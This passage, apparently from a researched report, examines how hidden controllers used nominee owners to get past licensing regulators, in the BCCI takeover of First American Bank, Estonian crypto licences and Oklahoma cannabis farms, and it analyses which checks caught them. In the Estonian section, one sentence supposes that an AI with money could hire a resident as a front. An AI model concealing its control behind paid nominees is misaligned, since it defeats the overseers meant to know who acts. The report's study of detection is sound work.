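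Corrigan and colleagues say the Fed could not have refused the takeover, because the law required evidence and the Fed had only suspicions. *The Regulators*, another chapter of the Senate report, accepts that the Fed could hardly have proved that the investors were nominees, since the documents were hidden abroad. But it argues that the investors' implausible and contradictory stories were enough to justify a refusal. It adds that the Fed asked the CIA and the State Department about the shareholders but neglected to ask about BCCI. The Comptroller's office never passed on the reports it had that BCCI used nominees elsewhere.

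The Senate report's argument is more convincing. The Fed had more than rumour, because a federal judge had found that the four original investors agreed to pool their votes, but two of them had just told the Fed that they invested separately. The draft EU guidelines described earlier would make a refusal easier, because they require the applicant to prove suitability.

The Fed also let BCCI act as the shareholders' investment adviser. This gave BCCI an innocent explanation for almost any contact with them that an examiner might notice later.

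### Loans that the shareholders did not have to repay

CCAH completed the takeover in April 1982 and renamed the company First American. According to the Federal Reserve Board's charges, Adham had already broken his promise by borrowing $13.1 million from BCCI on 2 March to pay the cash part of the price of his shares. A further $50 million loan came from a French bank with no declared part in the group, but BCCI indirectly guaranteed it.

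BCCI typically lent a client the money to buy CCAH shares and signed a side agreement that he need not repay the loan. The client gave BCCI the power to vote the shares and a transfer deed with the buyer's name left blank, so that BCCI could transfer them to someone else at any time. BCCI could sell the shares and keep the profit. It promised to cover any loss and paid the client a fee for the use of his name.

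An ordinary borrower who buys shares keeps any gain and must repay the loan even if the shares fall. BCCI's clients had given up any gain, did not have to repay their loans, and did not control the votes, yet the share register still named them as owners. In December 1982, BCCI bought 15,050 of Adham's shares for $27.1 million and left them registered in his name.

Based on the percentages in the application, the seven shareholders whom the Fed later named as nominees together held about 56% of CCAH. The Fed charged that BCCI controlled at least 25% at the time of the takeover and about 60% by 1991. BCCI kept the side agreements in its offices overseas, sometimes in the private offices of Abedi and his deputy, Swaleh Naqvi, so an examiner could have read every document at First American without finding them.

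BCCI had less control over First American than over its own branches. *BCCI in the United States, Part Two*, which continues the Senate report's account, describes strong influence in New York, where BCCI officers found the new bank's premises and Abedi approved the lease. Naqvi also told Altman to hire a BCCI man as one of the new bank's senior officers. But Clifford and Altman resisted BCCI's interference in the banks around Washington. When BCCI's managers pushed too hard for control, the two lawyers appealed to Abedi, who usually restrained them. Five other directors told a House committee that BCCI did not control the bank's decisions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *First American Board Members Deny They Knew of Bank Ties to BCCI*. The committee was sceptical, but the directors' testimony may have matched most of what they saw.

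BCCI's restraint in directing First American made its ownership harder to detect. A supervisor who studies minutes and interviews managers is looking for evidence that someone else is giving instructions, and a hidden controller who is content to own a growing business need not give many.

### Nine years to exposure

First American's purchase of the National Bank of Georgia in 1987 gave the Fed a second chance. The seller was Ghaith Pharaon, a Saudi businessman and BCCI client. An official at the Comptroller's office had met him in 1978 and concluded that he could be Abedi's "alter ego". The office still let him buy the bank, because the bank was in financial trouble and might not have found another buyer.

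This time the Fed's Richmond branch asked where First American had got its money. A lawyer using information from Altman replied that shareholders had borrowed against their shares to provide less than 5% of the $150 million CCAH had recently raised, and the Fed approved the purchase. According to the charges the Federal Reserve Board (1998) published with its later settlement, Clifford and Altman alone had borrowed $14.9 million of it, or about 10%, from BCCI.

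In September 1988 a BCCI officer, Amjad Awan, told an undercover agent that First American belonged to BCCI. "Those guys are just nominee shareholders," he said, according to a transcript quoted in the Los Angeles Times (1991). The agent was investigating drug money, and the Fed did not obtain the tape for two years. A tax investigator did alert the Fed in December 1988. The Fed then asked First American's managers and lawyers about BCCI. They were much the same people who had reassured it in 1981, and the Fed closed its review in February 1989 when they said nothing was wrong.

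A Bank of England official mentioned in late 1989 that some of First American's shareholders had loans from BCCI. The Fed then asked Altman for details of every such loan, whatever its purpose. He sent back a letter in which Naqvi called the information confidential. The Bank of England soon learned much more, but it was trying to save BCCI from collapse and kept what it knew from the Fed.

Robert Morgenthau, the Manhattan district attorney, was running a criminal investigation of BCCI. In November 1990 his office told the Fed that, according to a confidential source, a report by BCCI's auditor, Price Waterhouse, described large loans secured on CCAH shares. Price Waterhouse at first refused to let the Fed see the report. A Fed examiner read it in London on 10 December, nine years and three months after the approval. It showed more than $1 billion of such loans on which the borrowers were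 not paying. Regulators in several countries closed BCCI on 5 July 1991.

The borrowers lied when the Fed asked about the loans, but BCCI had always had to record them in its own accounts, and its auditor had to decide whether they were likely to be repaid. The auditor had been pressing BCCI to lend less against CCAH shares since at least 1986. Promising nominees that they need never repay protects the nominees, but it leaves the lender with a growing amount of unpaid loans. BCCI could hide them from the Fed as long as no regulator had the right to inspect the whole group.

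### Penalties and new rules

The Fed fined BCCI $200 million in July 1991 and moved to ban Abedi, Naqvi, Adham, Fulaij and five others from American banking. In December BCCI pleaded guilty to federal and New York charges, which included acquiring CCAH shares by financing other people's purchases. Its liquidators gave up about $500 million of its American assets. The Federal Reserve Board (1997) later fined Pharaon $37 million and banned him for life for acting as BCCI's secret nominee when he bought a Californian bank in 1985.

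BCCI also had state-licensed offices in the United States under its own name. In their testimony, Corrigan and colleagues asked Congress to require federal approval for foreign banks' offices, and Congress did so in the Foreign Bank Supervision Enhancement Act of 1991. The Act generally expects a foreign bank's home country to supervise the whole group comprehensively, a condition BCCI could not have met. This requirement is sensible because it gives some regulator access to the bank's books, but it helps less against a hidden controller that is not a bank and never applies for anything in its own name.

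### Did the lawyers know?

Clifford and Altman became First American's chairman and president, and they always denied knowing that BCCI owned it. According to the journalist Stuart Taylor's *From Statesman to Front Man*, their defence was that BCCI had deceived them, as it had its auditors and regulators around the world. Manhattan and federal prosecutors did not believe them and brought separate indictments on the same day in July 1992. Taylor reports that the two men had made a combined profit of $9.8 million in 20 months by buying and selling shares in the company.

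They had bought those shares with BCCI's money, on loans for which they were not personally liable. In a January 1978 telex, Sami reported that Clifford had heard BCCI's strategy and "blessed the acquisition", but Clifford later said he was not yet involved at that time. His firm's bill also covered work that month.

The evidence on the other side is weaker but not negligible. The telex is one BCCI officer's account to his boss, and it does not record what he told Clifford. Abedi made a point of meeting the two lawyers without other BCCI staff present. The Senate report presents this as a way to preserve deniability, but it would also have helped him keep things from them. BCCI's managers also complained that Altman interfered in a bank they regarded as their own.

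A New York jury acquitted Altman in 1993, and Clifford, who was in his eighties and ill, never stood trial. No court found that either man knew who owned the bank. In 1998 both men settled with the Federal Reserve Board without admitting its allegations. They gave up most of their CCAH shares, worth about $5 million, for the benefit of BCCI's depositors and creditors. Altman agreed not to work in banking without the Fed's permission. Because of Clifford's age and health, the Fed dropped its attempt to ban him.

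If they did not know, Clifford's assurance in 1981 was sincere, which made it more useful to BCCI than a lie. He would have had nothing to hide under questioning, and the threat of prosecution would not have deterred him from saying what he believed. He told the hearing, "I know of no present relationship." Read literally, this covers only what he knew, but the Fed relied on it as evidence about BCCI.

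A lawyer's reputation is a good reason to think that he believes what he tells a regulator, but a much poorer guide to whether he has checked it. The Fed could have asked Clifford which bank statements and loan agreements he had seen, and whether he had obtained them from anyone other than his clients and BCCI. An honest lawyer who had seen none would have had to say so, and might have been alarmed by his own answer.

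The shareholders who signed the side agreements giving BCCI the votes and the profits must have known that they were lending their names, but the people who vouched for them, including their lawyers, did not need to know this. A hidden controller can therefore recruit a few knowing nominees and rely on respectable people, who may sincerely believe in those nominees, to persuade the regulator.

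## Estonian cryptocurrency licences: invented and unwitting directors

BCCI needed very rich investors and a former Secretary of Defense to get one bank past the Federal Reserve, but cryptocurrency firms in Estonia could put ordinary people in the named posts. *Tales from the Crypto* (Laine, Kund and colleagues, 2023), an investigation by several European newsrooms, found a plumber who had been a director of 24 of these firms. He told the reporters that he was usually "just a shell" and did not know how many millions went through the firms.

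### One ground for refusal

In 2017 Estonia became the first EU country to license firms that exchange cryptocurrency or store it for customers. The Financial Intelligence Unit (FIU), which also receives reports of suspected money laundering, handled the applications. In principle it could refuse one only if somebody connected with the company had a criminal conviction, according to the FIU's *The Risks Related to Virtual Asset Service Providers in Estonia* (2022). Firms also named a contact person to deal with the FIU and report suspicious transactions. Somebody who knew nothing about money laundering could hold that post if they had a clean record. A former official told reporters that applicants sued whenever the FIU refused them, and that the FIU repeatedly lost.

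The licence was also cheap. CoinGeek's *389 digital asset firms shut down in Estonia amid tough new laws* (2023) reports that a later law tripled the fee to €10,000, so it had been about €3,300, and parliament had already raised it once before that. Foreign owners could leave most of the work to local company-formation agencies, and Laine and colleagues traced 668 firms to three of them. Many owners also used e-residency, which gives foreigners an Estonian digital identity they can use to run a company from abroad. By 2021, 44% of licensed firms had at least one current or former e-resident among their owners, directors or other connected people. Many firms admitted to the FIU that they had applied in Estonia only because a licence there was easy and cheap to get.

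The FIU's figures show how fast the licences multiplied:

| Period | New licences | Licences declared void | Firms licensed at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late November 2017 to 2018 | 1,130 | 37 | 603 |
| 2019 | 1,305 | 97 | 1,234 |
| 2020 | 325 | 1,808 | 473 |
| 2021 | 86 | 329 | 381 |

The columns don't add up because many firms held two licences. Until March 2020, exchanging cryptocurrency and storing it required separate ones, as the Estonian Financial Intelligence Unit (FIU, 2024) explains in its yearbook for 2023. The FIU issued 2,846 licences in total in just over four years. According to unofficial statistics it cites, nearly 55% of the world's cryptocurrency firms were in Estonia by mid-2021. But none of the world's 30 largest had an Estonian licence at the end of that year.

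### Who held the posts

The FIU looked for fronts by sending a questionnaire in summer 2021 to all 603 firms with a valid licence, of which 513 replied, and by interviewing people named in applications. The reporters matched official data on the 1,644 firms that held licences between 2017 and 2022 with company records in Estonia and Lithuania, and examined 291 firms closely. They picked the 291 partly for warning signs, such as an entry on FinTelegram, a website that collects complaints about investment firms. The share of bad firms among the 291 is therefore weak evidence about the rest.

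Some career histories were false. Three companies gave the FIU the CV of a board member who had supposedly worked on money-laundering controls at large banks, and all three got licences. In 2021 the FIU interviewed the board member about a change to a licence and found that they knew little about money-laundering controls and had never worked for the employers on the CV. The FIU then withdrew the three licences and reported a suspected crime. A call to one of the banks would probably have exposed the false CV before the licences were issued. According to the plumber's LinkedIn profile, he had almost 20 years of experience in finance and banking. When the reporters mentioned this, he was surprised and called it a mistake, so somebody else may have written it.

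Other directors knew they held the post but had no idea what the business did. In one firm, the Estonian board members had moved abroad, so they asked a friend who looked after the company's IT to join the board. The friend had no contract and no pay. At an interview with the FIU, the friend didn't know how many customers the firm had or how much money it handled. When an official showed them the amount on paper, they could not count the zeros. The FIU decided the appointment was fictitious, and the firm gave up its licence.

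Firms apparently named some people as directors and contact persons without telling them, according to an FIU finding reported by eesti.ca. The FIU's study and yearbooks describe individual cases of fictitious appointments but don't count them, so nobody outside the agency can say how common unwitting appointments were. The reporters' examples rest mostly on the people's own accounts. A Dutchman who officially managed one firm told them that someone had abused his identity. His account is harder to accept because he and a compatriot had opened six cryptocurrency firms in Estonia within three months in 2018, and official records also name him as a money-laundering expert at several firms. However, a thief with his documents could have used his name at all of these firms.

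Arbismart, an investment platform with an Estonian licence, presented customers with a chief executive, a chief technology officer and a head of business development who did not exist. Actors in a Moscow studio played its employees in promotional videos. But the owner Arbismart declared to the Estonian state was a real Ukrainian, a casual building worker with unpaid utility bills. Customers had no way to check an executive's passport, so Arbismart could show them invented people. It needed someone with a real identity for the state's records, and a poor person was easy to find.

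The reporters also identified four people who had together served more than 60 firms as directors or anti-money-laundering officers: the plumber, a taxi driver deep in debt, a bankrupt welder banned from business, and a 65-year-old man in subsidised housing. The 65-year-old served eight firms from his room. He denies that he was a nominee and says he studied hard for the work. Eesti Firma, the agency behind those firms, answered that the FIU had checked his competence and approved him, so the approval of a weak candidate had given the people who supplied him a defence.

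Many firms also shared addresses. As of July 2021, 426 firms had originally registered at four addresses in Tallinn. The FIU's summary gives this as about two-thirds of licensed firms, but its main text gives nearly five-sixths. Two-thirds fits better with the 641 licences valid that June.

### The 2020 reform creates a market for residents

Estonia first tightened the rules in March 2020. Cryptocurrency firms had to have a place of business and a management board in Estonia, and existing licence holders had until 1 July to comply. VIXIO's *Criminals Find Payment Solutions In Estonia-Licensed Crypto Exchanges* describes a new "fit and proper" check for applicants. The FIU began to examine the reputation, knowledge and experience of board members, owners and contact persons, as well as their criminal records.

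Firms could easily meet the residence requirement on paper. Formation agents and some law firms sold them a local address, board member or shareholder. By July 2021 about five-sixths of licensed firms had only one Estonian person or company among their owners and board members, excluding contact persons and founders. The 15 largest handled €17.7 billion in a year and had 27 employees in Estonia between them. The FIU concluded that the 2020 changes had not achieved their purpose, because many firms treated local presence as a formality.

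The FIU says at the start of its study that most licensed firms had good links with Estonia and sensible business plans, but later argues at length that most had weak links and poor controls. The figures support the later claim.

The reform had required a resident but at first did little to check whether that person ran anything. A hidden controller could hire an Estonian resident, and so could an AI with a way to pay. Hiring one cost little, and the IT worker joined the board as a favour. In Lithuania, where many of the same agents later worked, one law firm advertised for anti-money-laundering officers to work one to 20 hours a month, as a side job suitable for students.

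### Re-examining every licence

A second, much harsher reform took effect on 15 March 2022. It raised the standards for IT systems, managers and contact persons, made an internal audit compulsory and greatly increased the capital requirements (Estonian Financial Intelligence Unit [FIU], 2023). Firms also had to give detailed information about their board members, according to CoinGeek. Existing holders had to apply to amend their licences by 15 June 2022, which let the FIU reconsider firms it had approved when it had almost no power to refuse.

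Interviews were central to the FIU's licensing work. It recorded 167 in 2023, twice as many as before. It asked board members basic questions about the owners, the customers and their own duties. Like the Treasury Committee's question to Paul Flowers, these were easy to ask, and they worked because many of the fronts had apparently come unprepared. In earlier interviews, some board members had tried to answer with outside help.

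Officials also compared documents and found that several firms had submitted business plans with the same forecasts, errors of logic and spelling mistakes. This suggested that the firms had bought the plans from the same supplier. Other firms' websites did not match what they had told the FIU. Some left out the Estonian board members named to the FIU, or advertised in far more countries than the application mentioned. In some cases, a board member abroad made the strategic decisions, not the Estonian one.

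One weakness of any suitability test is that whoever controls a rejected firm can keep proposing new people until one passes. Two courts helped the FIU limit this in the case of a company that named a board member who lacked the required reputation, submitted an amended application that also failed, and then wanted another chance. They held that a firm must itself make sure its managers are suitable and may not use the FIU to test one person after another. The Tallinn Circuit Court added that a firm's credibility must be beyond doubt when it gets a licence, so the FIU need not approve a doubtful firm and hope to catch problems later. That judgment was not yet final when the FIU described it.

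The FIU lost a different dispute in June 2023, when the same court ordered it to issue licences by default. It issued eight, but by the end of the year it had revoked them because the firms had not met the 2022 rules.

### What the checks caught and what the costs drove out

Estonia had 1,234 licensed firms at the end of 2019 and 53 at the end of 2023. The figures don't support attributing most of this fall to the closer examination of directors.

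The largest round of cancellations came in 2020, when the FIU declared 1,808 licences void, mainly because many firms had not started business within six months and others had missed the July deadline for the new rules. Only eight of that year's cancellations resulted from a supervisory inspection. To cancel an unused licence, an official has to establish only that the firm is not trading and does not need to assess its directors. The cancellations were still useful, because the FIU suspected that some owners had obtained licences in order to sell the company later. In those cases, the people it had checked would not have been the people who ran the business.

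Fintech Baltic's *100 Active Authorisations in Estonia for Providing Virtual Asset Services* reports that, after the second reform, the FIU counted 389 licences that had lapsed by 1 May 2023. Firms had given up nearly 200 of them, and the FIU had revoked almost as many. These categories don't clearly separate firms that left because of cost from firms caught using fronts. Some revocations were unrelated to fronts, because the FIU also cleared out old types of licence and revoked others whose holders never sent the new documents.

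Some firms, however, surrendered their licences because the FIU had found serious problems. Garantex, one of the largest firms, mainly served high-risk foreign customers, and inspectors who visited in December 2021 found that it had failed to identify over 90% of its clients. It gave up its licence on 24 February 2022. Laine and colleagues write that the FIU stripped Garantex of the licence, but the FIU says that the firm surrendered it and would otherwise have lost it. The United States imposed sanctions on Garantex that April. In its statistics, the FIU counts Garantex together with firms that left only because they found Estonia too expensive.

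Renewal applications give a better estimate of the effect of cost. According to the law firm Sorainen, only 135 firms applied to renew by the June 2022 deadline. The Council of Europe reports 369 valid licences in early May, so well over half of the holders apparently left without letting the FIU examine them under the new rules. They may have been unwilling to put up the capital and pay the fee, or had a director who would have failed an interview, and an outsider can't tell which. Firms certainly struggled with the capital rules. By January 2023 they had to send an auditor's opinion on their own funds, and only eight did so on time. The FIU later ordered 24 firms to bring their funds up to the required level.

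At most 53 of the 135 applicants still had a licence at the end of 2023, so at least 82 dropped out during or after the examination. These are the firms that checks on managers could have affected. In 2023 the FIU itself ended about a third of the licences that lapsed, and it says firms often gave up the others when they realised they probably did not comply with the law. It doesn't publish how many failed because of a fictitious director. The cases show that interviews can expose such directors, but we don't know what share they found.

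### Moving to the next country

A firm that left Estonia could start again in another EU country, because each country still had its own rules for cryptocurrency businesses. Hodltech, another large firm, gave up its licence in June 2022 after the FIU found serious failures. It told the FIU it would move to a neighbouring country with lower standards. Its owners then merged the company into another, which removed it from the business register and forced the FIU to drop the proceedings against it.

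Lithuania was a popular destination. Laine and colleagues found at least 68 companies there that shared a name, brand or web address with an Estonian firm. Their comparison would miss any firm that changed all three, but 68 is only about 4% of the 1,644 firms Estonia had licensed. The reporters' claim that the same people moved on is well supported for particular firms, but much less so for the industry as a whole.

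Arbismart, one of the firms that moved, complained of "draconian" Estonian rules and named a different Ukrainian as the owner of its Lithuanian company. The reporters telephoned this man, who was by then serving in the Ukrainian army. The personal details were his, but he said he had never heard of Arbismart and that people had stolen his identity before. If he was telling the truth, the company's papers used a real person's details without his consent, so even the identity check had failed.

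Lithuania required €125,000 in share capital. Payeer, a payment firm that had left Estonia, produced an expert's report valuing a cryptocurrency wallet at exactly that amount. Public records show that somebody moved the same amount out of the wallet in January 2023.

### One EU rulebook from the end of 2024

The EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) was supposed to reduce these differences by replacing national licences with common rules. A firm licensed in one member state can serve customers in all of them. Estonia also moved licensing from the FIU to Finantsinspektsioon, its general financial supervisor. Owners and managers must have a spotless reputation, relevant qualifications and enough experience, according to Finantsinspektsioon's *Yearbook 2025*, and the supervisor checks where the capital comes from.

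Firms with old licences could keep trading for up to 18 months in Estonia, 12 in Lithuania and six in Latvia, according to *MiCA CASP Accounting in Estonia*, a page by the accountancy business Tech Accounting. The Estonian period ended on 1 July 2026. Two days earlier, the Estonian Financial Intelligence Unit (FIU) announced that it had revoked the licence of the company behind the well-known exchange Zondacrypto (*The Financial Intelligence Unit revokes the operating licence*, 2026). The company had ignored an order to comply with its licence conditions. It had held the licence since October 2020, throughout the second reform. The FIU said that it mainly assessed whether a firm's documents met the law and had no mandate to check whether clients' assets were safe or even existed.

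Finantsinspektsioon received five applications for the new licence in 2025. It had granted none by March 2026, when 67 firms licensed elsewhere in the EU were already operating in Estonia, according to Chambers' *Fintech 2026* (2026). Every firm then serving Estonians under the new rules had therefore passed another country's checks on its owners and managers. If one of those countries accepts a front, Estonian customers are exposed too, however strict their own supervisor has become. These figures don't prove that other countries were too lenient, because Estonia is a small market and a large exchange has good commercial reasons to get its licence somewhere else.

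Under the old national rules, a firm refused in one country could still apply in another, and Payeer's case shows that a bad result at home could matter little. Common standards make it more likely that a second authority would refuse the same managers for the same reasons, but officials in each country still have to judge the evidence, and a firm can apply through a new company with different people in the named posts. The second authority would need to know what the first had found, and even a complete list of refusals and revocations might not include this. The FIU concluded that Payeer lacked a proper business reputation and sent it a draft decision to revoke its licence. Payeer surrendered the licence before the decision became final, so it could truthfully tell the next regulator that Estonia had never revoked it.

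## Oklahoma cannabis licences: residents paid to be owners

Some Oklahoma law firms supplied out-of-state cannabis growers with a local majority owner, much as Estonian formation agents sold foreign firms a local board member. Oklahoma officials call such people "ghost owners". Kathleen Windler, a 68-year-old paralegal, became the majority owner of about 300 cannabis businesses on paper, and each agreed to pay her $3,000 a year. The Frontier, a non-profit newsroom, reported her case in a joint investigation with the radio station KOSU.

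### Residents must hold three-quarters

Oklahoma voters legalised medical marijuana in June 2018 and limited non-residents to 25% of any licensed business. A year later, the legislature required residents to make up 75% of a company's owners, managers, officers and board members, as Judge Phillips explains in the federal appeals court decision *United States of America v. Matthew Alan Stacy* (2025). It defined a resident as someone who had lived in the state for the two years before applying, or for five continuous years out of the previous 25. Applicants also had to disclose every ownership interest, including stakes in any other company that ran the farm.

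A grower needed a licence from the Oklahoma Medical Marijuana Authority (the Authority) and a registration from the state's Bureau of Narcotics (the Bureau). The Authority had 90 days to decide on an application, worked only from documents, and had to approve any application that met the listed criteria. The Frontier reports that by early 2022 the Authority had visited fewer than half of the businesses it had licensed. The documents could prove that somebody had lived in Tulsa for two years, but not that she had invested in a farm or would receive any money from it.

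Woodward (2021), the Bureau's spokesman, told the state senate that Oklahoma's attractions included cheap licences, cheap land and loose regulations. Marijuana was also profitable, with wholesale prices at first exceeding $3,000 a pound, according to KGOU's *Growers say Oklahoma's cannabis bonanza is going to pot* (2026). Many newcomers had the money and the land but had not lived in the state for two years, so they were willing to pay to use a resident's name.

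### What a name cost

Helen Carrillo, a resident involved in more than sixty of these companies, told investigators she received $5,000 for each licence that used her name. That is less than the early wholesale price of two pounds of marijuana. If she was paid for every company, she made at least $300,000. Windler's 300 agreements would have brought in $900,000 in a full year if every client had paid.

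The clients paid more than the residents received. Matthew Stacy, the lawyer who set up Carrillo's companies, had his clients pay up to $15,000 a year to the company that held the licence, and the residents were paid out of that money. Lue and Julie Her, a couple from California, paid about $15,000 to Jones Brown, the law firm where Windler worked.

The residents' fees look low for work that could lead to a felony charge, but Windler says her employers told her the agreements were legal. Someone who believes this will charge for the use of her name but not for the risk of prison. A lawyer's reassurance therefore made straw owners cheaper as well as easier to find.

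The work was minimal. Windler's agreements gave her no share of the profits, no say in decisions and no claim to the company's property. Carrillo said she was "out of it completely" apart from the payments.

### Where the owners came from

Intermediaries often recruited people they already knew. The Oklahoma Attorney General said that about 400 marijuana farms listed employees of Jones Brown as 75% owners. Four employees admitted to investigators that applications had used their names, according to Ganjapreneur's *Two Oklahoma Attorneys Charged With Ghost Owner Medical Cannabis Scheme*. Federal prosecutors allege that Chong Iu Phu, an estate agent who worked with Stacy, listed one of his employees and both his parents. His mother appeared on more than 15 applications, according to the indictment described in Southwest Ledger's *Attorney indicted on 42 marijuana charges to stand trial* (2024).

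Others allegedly recruited more widely. News 9's *OBN, AG Credit Collaboration After Multi-County Grand Jury Indicts 3* reports that a grand jury indicted Kody Sumter, who is accused of finding residents to serve as straw owners. The trade publication CRB Monitor found Sumter's own name on the licences of 63 businesses. The newspaper columnist Lang (2022) describes Stacy's alleged recruits as people with established residency and clean records, so checking their identity or character would have found nothing wrong.

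One resident testified that she had consented to a single application, but Stacy used her name on others. Another said she had never consented to any. In *Metro Attorney and Metro Real Estate Broker Charged in "Ghost Licensing" Scheme*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Western District of Oklahoma also alleges that Stacy and Phu bought residents' personal details or arranged for others to buy them. Unlike the invented executives in Estonia, these were real people, and a lawyer who already had their details could easily reuse them.

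According to News 9's *State Narcotics Bureau Finds Out-Of-State Marijuana Businesses Recruited To Oklahoma* (2022), the Bureau said some of these intermediaries advertised for clients in Mandarin on websites and in newspapers. Phu was one of the few Mandarin-speaking estate agents in the state, and prosecutors say he also sold and rented land to his clients. A grower could therefore get a farm, a lawyer and a majority owner without personally having to persuade a resident.

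### The lawyers' defence

Stacy's clients ran their farms through a second company, which they owned and which received all the sales revenue. He did not tell either agency about this company when he applied. Jones Brown's lawyer argued in court that state law was vague about what counts as ownership, and that the firm was entitled to be creative within its wording.

The argument has some force, because a person can own shares and leave the business to others. But it is hard to say what Windler owned, since her agreements took away the profits, the property and the right to decide anything. The duty to disclose every interest in a company that operates the farm also weakens the argument.

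The federal courts rejected a similar defence from Stacy. Congress bars the Justice Department from spending money to prevent states from carrying out their medical marijuana laws, and Stacy argued that this protected him because he had complied with Oklahoma's. The appeal court held that he had not substantially complied. Its ruling allowed the prosecution to continue but was not a conviction.

### An empty field and a list of names

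A Bureau agent noticed that several registrations listed the same address in Blanchard, a town near Oklahoma City. The address, which appeared on more than 100 licences, was an empty field across the road from Stacy's house. The court dates the start of this investigation to 2018, although the federal charges cover conduct from August 2019.

Agents began to search his clients' farms in June 2020. By February 2021 they had inspected several that named Carrillo as an owner, and the workers did not know who she was. Asking workers about the owner was a very good test of who controlled a farm, because it required no financial records and nobody had thought to prepare the workers for the question. When the agents interviewed Carrillo that March, the number of licences in her name surprised her. Stacy explained the two companies to the agents by telephone the same day. The Bureau started to refuse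 his clients' registrations after a meeting in June 2021, roughly three years after the investigation began.

Windler's arrangement failed faster. She later said in a lawsuit that the authorities began investigating her and Jones Brown in late 2020. In April 2021 agents raided a farm near Pauls Valley that they said had a licence but no registration. They cut down 2,500 plants and later arrested Windler and her co-owner, Dao Feng. Windler then surrendered all 300 licences.

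The agencies already had most of this evidence in their own files, including the fact that one paralegal was the majority owner of 300 businesses. A routine search for anyone named on more than ten licences would have identified Windler, Carrillo and Sumter. Letters to named owners, listing every business in their names, might have alerted the residents who had not consented.

The same names recur because an intermediary has to find and persuade each new straw owner, but can reuse an old one with little extra effort. If the Authority had questioned anyone named on more than five licences, the 400 farms linked to Jones Brown would have needed at least 80 residents to avoid questions, far more than the four employees who admitted their part. Finding that many would have taken more work, and any of them might have revealed the scheme.

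However, counting names cannot find a straw owner who holds only one licence. The Hers found another resident and applied again after Windler surrendered their licence. A count also flags honest investors who own several farms, so inspectors can use it only to decide where to look.

### How many farms had hidden owners

The most widely quoted estimate comes from the Bureau, which in October 2022 was investigating "well over a thousand, if not close to two thousand" growers whose resident owner may have had no actual role (News on 6, 2022). Ponca City Now's *Ghost Owners May be Tied to Quarter of Oklahoma Medical Marijuana Business* gives the Bureau's figure as almost 25% of farms. Prosecutors' figures are narrower, covering only the two law firms. Ganjapreneur's *Oklahoma AG to Prosecute Attorney Accused of ‘Ghost Owner’ Medical Cannabis Scheme* reports that Stacy was accused of helping nearly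 400 farms.

| Farms | What the figure counts | Share of 7,400 licensed growers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to 2,000 | Resident owner may have had no role | 14% to 27% | Official suspicion |
| About 400 | Jones Brown employees listed as 75% owners | About 5% | Allegation in a criminal case |
| Nearly 400 | Farms that Stacy allegedly helped | About 5% | Allegation in a criminal case |
| 1 (Sun Light Farm) | Named resident was not the real owner | Under 0.1% | A judge's finding |

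The two law firms' figures add up to nearly 800 farms, or about 11% of growers, if no farm appears in both. The share is slightly uncertain because some of these farms had lost their licences by October 2022. About a tenth is the best-supported estimate, though it rests on allegations. A quarter is possible, because the Bureau knew of other brokers and law firms, but nobody has proved it.

The Bureau's definition could also count too many farms, because a resident who invested her own money and took her full share of the profits could be a genuine owner without any role in running the farm. Sun Light Farm is a clearer case. The Oklahoma Medical Marijuana Authority's *Oklahoma notches win in fight against fraudulent ownership of medical marijuana businesses* reports that a judge agreed with the Authority's investigators that the resident in the farm's ownership papers was not the real owner.

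The Oklahoma Bureau of Narcotics' *Medical Marijuana in Oklahoma* (2022) calculated that 1.2% of the licensed growers could supply every registered patient with a joint a day. This is good evidence that much of the crop left the state illegally, but it doesn't show that the farms had hidden owners, because a resident who really owns a farm can also sell marijuana illegally. The Bureau also said that straw ownership had not spread to dispensaries, the shops that sell to patients. But The Frontier reports that both dispensaries and farms lost their licences after Windler's arrest.

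### Charges, lost licences and prison

Prosecutors charged Windler with three felonies but dropped the case in November 2021. By then she had sued Jones Brown, claiming that its founders had duped her. Their lawyer replied that she knew exactly what was going on. Her agreements said she had no share of the profits, so she must have known that, but she may still have believed the arrangement was legal.

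Other alleged straw owners were charged. In December 2023 a grand jury indicted Richard Ignacio along with the two men accused of paying him, according to the Oklahoma Attorney General (2023). Sumter faced a charge of conspiracy to defraud the state. Carrillo and the two residents who disputed their consent instead gave evidence or statements in Stacy's case. Straw owners are often more useful to prosecutors as witnesses than as defendants, because they can say who paid them.

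The state charged Logan Jones and Eric Brown, who ran Jones Brown, with conspiracy to cultivate marijuana and with filing false documents. Stacy faced 13 felony counts in October 2022 and later faced 34. He, Phu and Phu's brother were indicted in federal court in April 2024 and faced possible life sentences. In September 2025, Stacy's state trial was set for January 2026. Jones, Brown and Stacy denied wrongdoing.

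Windler, a straw owner, had power over the growers who relied on her. Their contracts denied her any control, but the state accepted her surrender of the licences. The Hers had spent more than $50,000 on greenhouses, a nursery, labour and legal fees, and could not grow anything. Dozens of businesses sued the Authority to get their licences back, and judges let them keep operating while the cases were pending.

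The Bureau seized nearly $3.2 million in Feng's bank account, although his lawyer insisted that he had the right licence. Jeff Weng, who managed a licensed farm, received ten years in federal prison, according to *Chinese Nationals Sentenced to Serve 20 Years Collectively in Federal Prison*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Western District of Oklahoma. He was charged with drug trafficking, so the jury did not have to decide who owned the farm.

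### Fewer farms and a freeze on licences

In 2021 the legislature gave the Bureau $5 million in licence fees to investigate fraud. The next year the Bureau promised to investigate every applicant thoroughly, with powers to inspect a farm before registering it. The state later stopped issuing new business licences and has extended the freeze through 2028, according to RTTNews' *Oklahoma Requires DEA Registration For Medical Cannabis Manufacturers And Distributors* (2026). The Bureau also intends to enforce, from January 2027, a requirement that growers register with the federal Drug Enforcement Administration.

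The freeze makes changes of ownership more important, because a newcomer now has to buy into an existing business. Some owners complain that a transfer can take two years to approve. In KJRH's *OMMA director pushes back on marijuana business complaints*, the Authority's director replies that her agency has at most 90 days and that the Bureau does its own review afterwards.

Oklahoma had more than 8,000 licensed growers in early 2022 and 3,471 in July 2024. By spring 2026 it had roughly 4,000 licensed cannabis businesses of every kind, including shops and laboratories, according to Mondaq's *Federal Cannabis Rescheduling* (2026).

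The crackdown explains only part of the decline. The Bureau's director told CRB Monitor (2023) that it had shut more than 1,000 farms in three years, a total that includes both trafficking and straw ownership cases. Even if all those closures fell within the period, they would account for less than a quarter of the drop in growers. Prices also fell. One grower told KGOU that he now sells his marijuana for about $1,100 a pound, and the Authority's director blames supply and demand for the closures.

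## US telephone carriers: barred operators who return under new names

The United States has asked far less of telephone carriers than Oklahoma asked of cannabis farms, which each had to name a resident as majority owner. Many carriers get onto the network by filing a form, and people whom a court has banned from telemarketing can file under a new company name if somebody else signs.

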